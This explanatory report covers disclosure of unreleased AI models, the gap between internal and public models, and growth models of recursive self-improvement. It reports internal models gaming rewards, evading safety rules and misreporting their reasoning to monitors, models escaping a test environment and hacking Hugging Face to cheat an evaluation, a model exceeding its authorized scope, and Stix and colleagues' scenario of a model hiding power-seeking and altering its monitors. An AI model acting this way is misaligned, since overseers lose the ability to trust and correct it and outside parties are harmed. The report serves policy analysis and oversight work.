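# Disclosing what unreleased AI models can do, and tracking progress toward a possible intelligence explosion

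## Unreleased models and how far ahead of public ones they are

An unreleased model is a trained AI model that its developer has not made available outside the company, whether or not anyone outside knows it exists. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, typically use a new model internally for weeks or months before customers can. Use of a model only by its developer is called internal deployment. Staff use the newest model partly for research on the next one, having it write code, run experiments and generate training data.

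Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this makes progress faster and faster, compressing years of advances into months or less. The subject matters to people outside the industry because either would appear first in models that only company staff can use. The internal-public gap is how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its best released one, measured in months or test scores. There are few estimates of this gap, and they are rough.

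### From training run to release

Training a large language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns basic abilities by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and a capable model can find ways to raise it without doing the task as intended.

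During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at successive points. Staff can test or use each checkpoint as a working model while training continues, so the new model doesn't come into existence on any single day. Developers track its progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring. Many newer benchmarks test the model as an agent, meaning it works through many steps with little human input, using tools such as a terminal or a browser.

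Outsiders rarely get to see training checkpoints, but on 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, the testing organisation Apollo Research, will get selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, according to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post of 18 November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explained in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that employees can afterwards let the model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this point.

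*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early study of internal deployment for Apollo Research, points out that the internal version of a model may also differ from the product in its safeguards and permissions. Staff can therefore be ahead of the public by having a more capable model, or by having the same model with fewer refusals and more access.

AI developers now often release a model to selected partners first and to the public later, as Anthropic did with its Mythos line. The public learned of Mythos on 26 March 2026, when Anthropic acknowledged that it was testing the model after an accidental data leak, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. On 7 April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations and withheld it from everyone else because of what it could do for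 hackers, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Wider access came on 9 June, about eleven weeks after the leak, with Fable 5, a version of the same class of model with reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) covered this release as part of a general turn to selective access. The reduction in AI research ability matters most for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, because the public version is weaker at that work.

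When a developer releases a model publicly, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities and the results of its safety tests. A model that is never released may never get one, in which case outsiders have to rely on leaks, announcements or risk reports, in which some companies periodically assess the risk from all their models, including internal ones.

### Estimates of the gap

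In principle, the gap between internal and released models is simple to measure. Evaluators can run the best of each on the same benchmark, with the same tools, and record the difference in scores. They can also record when an internal model first reaches some score and how much time passes before a released model matches it. Both methods require access to the internal model, so outsiders have mostly relied on dates and whatever the companies let them see.

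*Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best publicly available ones as of early 2026. The paper gives no calculation for this figure, so it is an informed guess at best. It also doesn't cover all unreleased models, because the institute uses "undisclosed" only for those known solely to company staff.

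The same paper uses OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, as a historical case. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. That gap understates how long OpenAI had o3 before releasing it, because the company must have had a working version before the announcement. It also measures the delay for one model, not how far the company's best model was ahead of public ones. And o3 was publicly known during those four months, though few people could use it.

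The delay between finishing a model and releasing it doesn't show how far ahead of the public a company is at a given time. The lead grows when the company finishes a model and shrinks when it releases one. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and releases each one two months later. Its staff are a generation ahead of the public for two months, and then everyone has the same model for the next two. In practice, the lead probably seldom falls to zero, because companies keep training and have newer checkpoints for some of that time.

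METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has come closer to measuring this gap directly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used the models and how fast progress was going. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR mainly wanted to find out whether internal agents could start running without human knowledge or permission, but the exercise is also relevant to the gap between internal and public models.

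According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of METR's document, all four companies confirmed that they had shared their best models, and METR judged none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May 2026.

This finding gives a rough ceiling on how long the early-2026 models stayed ahead of what the public could read about. It compares models from February and March with the public record of mid-May, nine to thirteen weeks later, so the models could have had a lead of two or three months that ended before the comparison. "Publicly documented" is also a looser standard than "released": by then Anthropic had publicly described Mythos Preview, which most people could not use. The finding is consistent with the institute's two-month figure but does not confirm it.

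METR also had to rely on the companies' word that they had no better models internally. Any of the four companies could have left the exercise without public notice, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them, so the exercise did not show how far each company's unreleased models were ahead of its public ones. METR has since examined unreleased models at Anthropic in a separate investigation of the company's progress.

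### Models held back in late 2026

The two-month figure assumes that the internal model will be released. That was no longer a safe assumption by August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff were using heavily, alongside the restricted Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and data generation. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had no plans to release the model. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains in its ordinary research. The company saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from the earlier Opus 4.6 to Mythos. When no release is planned, a model's lead over public ones can't be measured in months until release and could only be expressed by comparing scores.

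OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In a post on 18 November, OpenAI said it had shelved the model to gain time to meet its safety criteria. A day earlier, however, the company had released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional use, as the Brazilian magazine Exame noted in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers therefore got the shelved model's successors a few weeks after it was due. A shelved model is thus weak evidence of a wide gap between unreleased and public models unless one also knows what the company released in its place.

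The most visible signs of what unreleased models can do come from mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, and OpenAI warned that the results without these proofs could contain errors. The same model produced the proof that OpenAI claimed in September had solved a famous problem about the equations that govern how fluids move. Mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it by late November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

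Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The first reports treated the proof as an unverified claim. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* also noted that the announcement did not specify which version of Claude he had used. Later coverage, including the same outlet's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), identified it as an internal version.

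The main result was verified within a day. On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of formal mathematics, certified the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one mathematicians mean by that name, and separate programs then checked the proof, which is about 17 million lines long. Alpöge also claims a more general version, which the certificate does not cover. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understands the argument.

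The result stands, but it is harder to judge how much it reveals about the gap between unreleased and public models. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* recounted that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. By his own account, he steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. OpenAI's effort on the fluid equations reportedly took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. The proper comparison would be a specialist using a released model with the same budget. Without that trial, nobody can say how much of the achievement came from the unreleased model and how much from the expert and the money. Part of the insiders' advantage is computing power at a scale few customers could buy.

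The broadest claim about the gap comes from an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the companies can release such models safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, some want the companies to stop training new models altogether, and others would keep future frontier models for internal use only.

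Mills's sources gave two technical reasons for their worry. They said that better models are better at gaming the rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting round safety rules when that raises the score, and that the newest internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people who monitor them. The second claim seems to conflict with METR's finding in early 2026 that the most advanced models still relied on written-out reasoning for hard tasks and that monitoring this reasoning would probably work. The models may have changed in the following eight months, or the employees may have been describing occasional episodes. Mills cites no test results that would show which explanation is right.

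All of her sources are unnamed, and the report gives no figure for the gap in months or benchmark points. It is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, since so many people described it and senior staff have voiced related fears under their own names, but it is much weaker evidence of the size of the lead. The companies' published replies did not address the size either. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson added that responsibility begins in training and extends to the company's own use of its models, that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model for more security work.

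### What widens the gap and what narrows it

Some of the delay before a model's release is ordinary engineering. According to the America First Policy Institute, engineers turn a finished model into a product by training it to refuse harmful requests, improving its performance on important jobs and building infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run. This takes weeks. Cost alone can also delay a release. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, an April 2026 commentary on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's statement that Mythos was very expensive to serve and that the company wanted it to be much more efficient before any general release. Running the model internally may still be worth the cost, because a few hundred researchers use far less computing power than millions of customers.

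Safety work adds to the delay before a model's release, especially as models grow more dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared machine-written fake news, and much of the field scoffed. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts that episode with Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. OpenAI now requires safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model behaves as intended) and accepts that they slow its releases.

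Delaying a model's release lets a company's staff keep using a better model than the public has, whereas delaying training gives the public models time to catch up with the internal ones. News coverage tends to conflate the two. In November, Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. This training delay should narrow the gap somewhat, or at least slow its growth, although smaller-scale research at the company continues.

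Restricted releases create a middle tier of users. Under programs such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, selected defenders get capabilities that the public does not, and the institute expects such programs to widen the gap between the best internal systems and what everyone else can use. Governments can also widen this gap. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign persons, and the company responded by cutting off all users. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. According to some reports, a successor to Mythos was finishing training at about that time, and the leaked text of the order did not cover successors.

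Besides danger and cost, companies have a competitive motive to hold a model back, which Stix and colleagues described in April 2025. Researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company. A model that can do part of their work speeds up the company's research, which yields a better model, which speeds up the research again, so whoever is ahead tends to pull further ahead. Selling such a model gives rivals the same tool. Stix and colleagues concluded that companies might gradually reduce external deployment, and that some of the most advanced systems might never be used outside the companies that built them.

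Model 2 appears to fit that prediction because it is heavily used internally and has no planned release. But it is only one case, and Anthropic's explanation, that companies train many experimental versions and sell few of them, accounts for it equally well. The steady flow of new products is evidence against any general tapering so far.

Money is the main reason for that flow. Both companies spent 2026 seeking investors, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. A company raising money needs products to sell, and an unreleased model earns nothing directly. Competition is another reason to release models. In April, Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other developers to release models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. Once a rival does so, a developer that still withholds its own model loses sales and does little to protect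 the public.

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra by only weeks, even though it found that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. It slowed the release in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. On 1 September it announced that the model had, and that a broad release would follow soon, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

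Partial release of this kind makes revenue depend less on openness. Revenue narrows the gap between unreleased and public models only if customers insist on a company's best model, and they may be content with a weaker one. Some of the people Mills spoke to favour keeping frontier models inside the companies and selling access through specialised products for business, science and mathematics, an arrangement Business Today also described. A company that did this could earn money from its strongest model without letting anyone outside use it directly.

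## Why the public and governments would want to know

If AI companies keep their strongest models for their own staff, outsiders can't use those models to find out what they can do, so somebody has to tell them. There are five main arguments for disclosing this before release. Some justify only a confidential report to officials, while others require telling the public too.

### Danger before release

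AI companies have mostly tested models for safety shortly before releasing them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that this is too late, because a powerful model can hurt people who have never used it while it is still inside the company. Car makers crash-test cars before selling them, and drug companies run clinical trials, because the main danger from those products is to the customer. The same approach suits AI if most of the harm comes from malicious users or mass adoption.

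Thieves could steal the model's weights (its parameters) and use them to do harm. Employees could use the model for their own purposes. Or the model, working as an agent, could pursue a goal nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Withdrawing a model from customers or staff ends the danger from that use, but someone could still steal the weights for as long as the company has them.

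An incident in July 2026 supported the argument. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. According to Mills, the models were unreleased. Testing them at the release stage would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, a separate company. The incident also complicates METR's advice to test earlier, because it happened during a test.

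METR argues that a company that exposes the public to a risk owes the public an account of its precautions. The company could test early, lock up the weights and watch its agents closely without telling anyone, and METR concedes that keeping a model secret gives it some protection. But there is also a practical reason for disclosure, because companies miss things when nobody checks their work. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who complains that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework." The article also gives the example of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, which the company's own tests failed to catch.

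These answers support independent checks and a public account of safety measures, but they don't require a company to announce each new capability immediately. METR compares this to software flaws, where responsible disclosure doesn't mean publishing a flaw the day it is found.

### Time for defenders to prepare

Some capabilities call for a quick warning. Transformer argues that if a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and government officials need to know immediately, because other developers will soon reach the same capability and defences take time to build. If the company tells defenders when it first notices the capability instead of at release, they gain the length of the internal-public gap as extra time to prepare. Two months may be enough to fix a browser but probably not to replace the software in hospital equipment.

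Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to Microsoft, Apple and other chosen organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model.

Software makers need bug reports and access to the model, which a press release doesn't provide, but private disclosure may reach too few of them. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an April 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, accepts that the largest vendors should go first but doubts that 50 companies, however well chosen, are enough. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers, and are least likely to find flaws in medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. An attacker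 who already understands one of those systems could supply the missing expertise and use the model for the rest.

Defenders outside the chosen group also need to judge how urgent the threat is. Anthropic published striking examples and reported 89 per cent agreement between Mythos's severity ratings and those of security contractors, but it did not say how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Researchers who examined similar models found that an AI that catches nearly every real bug also reports plausible but false ones in patched code. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models, so the advance may have been smaller than it looked. Schneier on Security therefore calls for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, which would help a hospital decide how worried to be without revealing specific bugs to attackers.

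Members of the public can help protect themselves from some dangers if they know about them. METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know that such a model exists can be more skeptical of pictures, which makes them harder to fool. A confidential briefing to officials would not give the public that knowledge.

### What a government can't see

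The America First Policy Institute makes a national-security case that concerns only the US government. It starts with two measures from June 2026, Executive Order 14409 and the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which agencies can test powerful models for up to 30 days before a developer gives them to trusted partners. Neither measure clearly covers a model that a company uses internally and has not announced. The institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole", though it acknowledges that the order provides for some coordination on models still in development.

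Foreign spies who steal a model that the government has never seen may end up with better hacking tools than the people defending American infrastructure. If the government knew about the model, it could at least prepare for what the model does. Rules that apply only when a model is released can also miss a developer entirely. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, so according to the institute, the government cannot see its work.

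The institute also warns about company staff, but its evidence for this is weaker. It claims that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals and that "perhaps as much as 50%" are unvetted Chinese nationals. The second figure is a guess at an upper limit, and nationality doesn't reliably predict who would misuse a model. The risk from insiders doesn't depend on nationality, as METR's version of the argument shows.

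Allied governments have even less information. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues published in April 2025, the leading American company has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI security institute before deployment. But the company counts only external deployment, so the British government remains unaware of the company's best models. The wording of Executive Order 14409 leaves much the same loophole.

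All of the institute's remedies would send information, or the models themselves, to agencies such as the National Security Agency and the Treasury. None would inform the public, and the argument for them includes no reason to do so.

A government that learns of a powerful hacking model will probably want to use it. The institute expects this, calling cyber capabilities at the level of Mythos 5 "must-haves" for the national-security agencies. A developer that reports a model could then end up supplying it to the government, and more people would have the model without anyone becoming more accountable for it. One of the institute's options, a periodic report on capabilities, largely avoids this by telling officials what a model can do without giving them access to it. But every recipient the institute names belongs to the executive branch, so Congress would depend on what the president's officials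 choose to pass on.

### A leap that only one company knows about

Stix and colleagues describe what could happen if a company's models sharply sped up its research while outsiders knew nothing of it. They begin with a rough calculation. Suppose that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, so that the same performance takes a third of the computing power. If AI raised that factor to nine, the company would make a year's progress at the old pace in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. (Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress. Strictly, it doubles the speed. A tripling would raise the factor to 27 and cut the time to four months.)

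Outsiders might not notice if AI progress accelerated because of better software. They have followed progress partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres, and this kind of acceleration needs no extra hardware. If a company also stops releasing its best models, outsiders lose their other main signal.

The AI itself could gain power. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that instructs a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, so its developers give it more resources and more freedom. Ethics reviews, legal limits and people who want to change its goal then slow the work down. Because getting around these obstacles works, training reinforces it, and the model learns to seek resources and avoid oversight. It hides this because its developers would put a stop to it if they found out. The model also helps build its successors and could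 alter the systems that monitor it, so ordinary checks may fail to catch the problem.

People could gain power in the same way. A company staffed mainly by AI systems could outcompete human businesses in almost any industry and make decisions faster than regulators could respond. Governments might come to depend on its models for intelligence analysis or cyber operations. The most extreme case Stix and colleagues consider is a coup. Traditional coups need many conspirators, but an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next model might need hardly anyone else.

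*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that puts dates on this idea. In January 2027 a company called OpenBrain has a model that triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. It withholds the model, citing the danger, and uses it for research. The only people who know the model's full abilities are a small group at the company, a few dozen US officials and the Chinese spies inside the firm. By June the company makes a year of algorithmic progress every month, while most academics and politicians still underestimate the pace. The public gets a cheaper version of the latest model in July. The scenario illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. In July 2025 its authors pushed back their median forecast for superhuman AI programmers by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

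A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that one company could get so far ahead without others noticing. To the commenter, this seems to require a sudden jump in capability rather than the expected regular acceleration, and such a valuable technology should attract many competitors. METR found in early 2026 that none of four leading companies had a model significantly beyond the publicly documented ones, which fits this view.

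A company can build a secret lead even without a sudden jump in capabilities. If it works at twice the old pace and releases nothing for six months, it will have made what used to be a year's worth of progress without outsiders seeing it. Competition limits how far one company can get ahead of its rivals, but it does much less to limit that company's lead over everyone else if the rivals also keep their models internal.

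Stix and colleagues want companies to share the capabilities of their internal systems with cleared staff and relevant government agencies, possibly in exchange for energy and help with security. That might be enough if the company were the only danger, but Kokotajlo thinks it wouldn't be. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the leaders of a secret project would bring in the White House to protect themselves, because a president who is already in on the project will tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor. He cites as precedent the Manhattan Project, which kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, confidential reports to the executive branch would add people to the group keeping the secret but do little to restrain that group. How widely companies must disclose under this argument therefore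 depends on whether one trusts the officials who would read the reports.

### Evidence for voters and legislators

The democratic argument for disclosure requires informing the public from the start. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House, and Kokotajlo made this argument in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill they disagreed about. They agreed that nobody knew how far AI would advance in the next decade, and that the best information was inside a few companies that now rarely published their research. Those companies all said they wanted society to settle AI policy democratically. Ball and Kokotajlo replied that people can't deliberate about systems they know nothing about. An ill-informed public could pass harmful laws, or fail to act when action was needed.

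Under one proposal, a company would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. It would disclose only that it had observed the capability, not how it achieved it, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and a redacted document explaining why their internal models won't cause a catastrophe. The law would protect whistleblowers.

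Anthropic has itself made part of this case, arguing in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* that disclosure rules could give policymakers the evidence they need to decide whether further regulation is warranted.

Lawmakers deciding whether to slow AI down need to know how fast it is moving, and released models can mislead them about that. They therefore need fresh evidence, even though a two-month delay in benchmark scores may seem unimportant when a bill takes a year to pass.

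METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the acceleration came from unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Wildeford also thinks the acceleration is visible only if you count the internal models.

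Members of Congress have had to rely on the press. Responding to the anonymous accounts in Mills's article, which included no measurements, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year, IBTimes UK reported.

Official disclosure can also leave people poorly informed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August made its research speed-up sound smaller than the private version did. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster, in a statement included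 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But he accepted that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress, and that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

### What the public needs and what a government needs

A government needs details that the public can do without. The periodic reports that the America First Policy Institute suggests would list weaknesses in unreleased models and in the infrastructure that runs them, and publishing that list would help thieves. A voter deciding whether to support a slowdown needs to know roughly what the best models can do, how quickly they are improving and whether their developers have credible plans for controlling them, but doesn't need algorithms or a list of security holes.

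Governments also need this information sooner than the public does. Officials may have to act within days, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a report that arrives a month late could be useless to them. The public can usually wait a few weeks for a summary, which would give software makers time to fix the flaws the model had found.

Industry, civil society and rival states also have reasons to want this information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to industry and civil society as well as to government. Developers could use it to manage their own risks, and policymakers to write better-targeted rules. A rival state would want more information than any of these groups. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which supports a proposed agreement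 between the United States and China, considers who should have real-time access to data centres, because the agreement has to work without either side trusting the other.

Outside scientists need access to the models themselves to look for signs of misalignment (goals that differ from what the developers intended). Kokotajlo would have companies give at least 10,000 external researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. His rough guess is that his transparency measures together would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He expects that only a few dozen people would otherwise be responsible for judging whether the newest systems are trustworthy, so even a tenfold increase would be a large improvement.

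Giving evaluators confidential access doesn't reliably inform the public. In the post *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had just run a months-long effort to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI complains that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. This person argues that full openness about research would make AI much simpler to govern, because it would help people work out what the rules should be and enforce them.

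### Release as a form of disclosure

A company can also inform the public by releasing the model. Anyone can then test it without needing the company's permission or relying on its choice of benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, argues that people concerned about safety give this benefit too little weight, and that holding a model back on safety grounds may do more harm than good.

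The post describes AI development as a loop in which a company uses one model internally to build a better one, releases the better one, and then uses it internally to build the next. A model that could seize power would find it easier to do so after release, but its goals would depend on the earlier model that did the research. By the time the company tested it for release, it might be able to fake good behaviour, and competition would push the company to release it anyway. Delaying release at that stage therefore gives little protection from such a model. The delay also gives society less time to understand the technology, leaves its power with fewer people, and keeps outside researchers from using a tool that could help them make AI safer.

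The post advises against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. If a model is close to automating AI research, it would be best to release it before using it for that research. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, and the post tentatively concludes that the company should have released the model soon after training.

Misuse is an obvious objection to release. The post says that delaying release probably reduces the danger from criminals and terrorists in the short term, but that the effect is unclear over one to five years and probably harmful after that. A larger drawback of release may be that rivals would use the model to speed up their own AI research. The post argues, with little confidence, that the benefits of release outweigh this too.

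If the benefits of release come mainly from people knowing what a model can do, a company could keep a dangerous model internal and publish its test results, avoiding much of the harm from delaying release. Schneier on Security takes roughly this position, asking for more data and wider access for researchers without insisting on general release. The AI Futures Project expects that giving access only to selected partners would miss most of the benefits, because only full release would reveal a model's true capabilities and make society at large aware of them. Publishing test results would also not share the model's power with anyone outside the company.

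The post suggests that companies could release models with safeguards that block their use for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. These safeguards would make a release less useful to rivals but also less informative, since people can't judge from Fable 5 how good Mythos 5 is at AI research.

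## How AI research by AI could accelerate, and what would show it

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The Situational Awareness essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* quotes this passage and predicts that hundreds of millions of AIs doing AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

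Good didn't consider how hard each improvement would be. If the easy discoveries come first, machines could keep designing better machines but take longer each time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with growth models, which economists developed to explain how research raises productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it so differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. The company said in June that it had not reached that point. Other people use the term for any case of AI helping to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even if a company added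 no more staff or computing power.

### A simple growth model

Let S be the level of a developer's software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing power. Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Let K be all the research anyone has done so far. The simplest model assumes that

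S = K^r

The exponent r is the return to research. If doubling research input doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*).

While people do the research, K grows only as fast as a company can hire researchers and buy them computers. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, K grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research.

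To double S, the AI researchers must multiply K by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the researchers also work twice as fast as they did one doubling earlier, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Return to research | Months for each of the first four doublings | Months until software is 16 times better |
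|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 31 |
| r = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 |
| r = 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 79 |

With r = 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last, which is more than the doubled speed can make up for. Progress therefore slows down, but the software still becomes 16 times better in under seven years without any new chips.

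Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the extreme case in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. No real software can do that. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore assumes that returns get worse as software approaches the limits of what computers can do, so even an explosion eventually slows in its model. How much software improves before then depends on how far away those limits are.

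### What could slow the loop

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people have to do some of it, their speed limits how fast the whole project can go. If a tenth of the work on a project still needs a person, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the other nine-tenths instantly. Cunningham and colleagues give "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying, as an example of what AI agents may lack.

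Adding more AI researchers may also help less than the model assumes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that two teams that make the same discovery are hardly more useful than one. A million copies of an AI researcher would greatly speed up research only if there were enough different useful tasks for them and someone could combine the results.

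Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, AI systems that think faster may just spend more time waiting for results.

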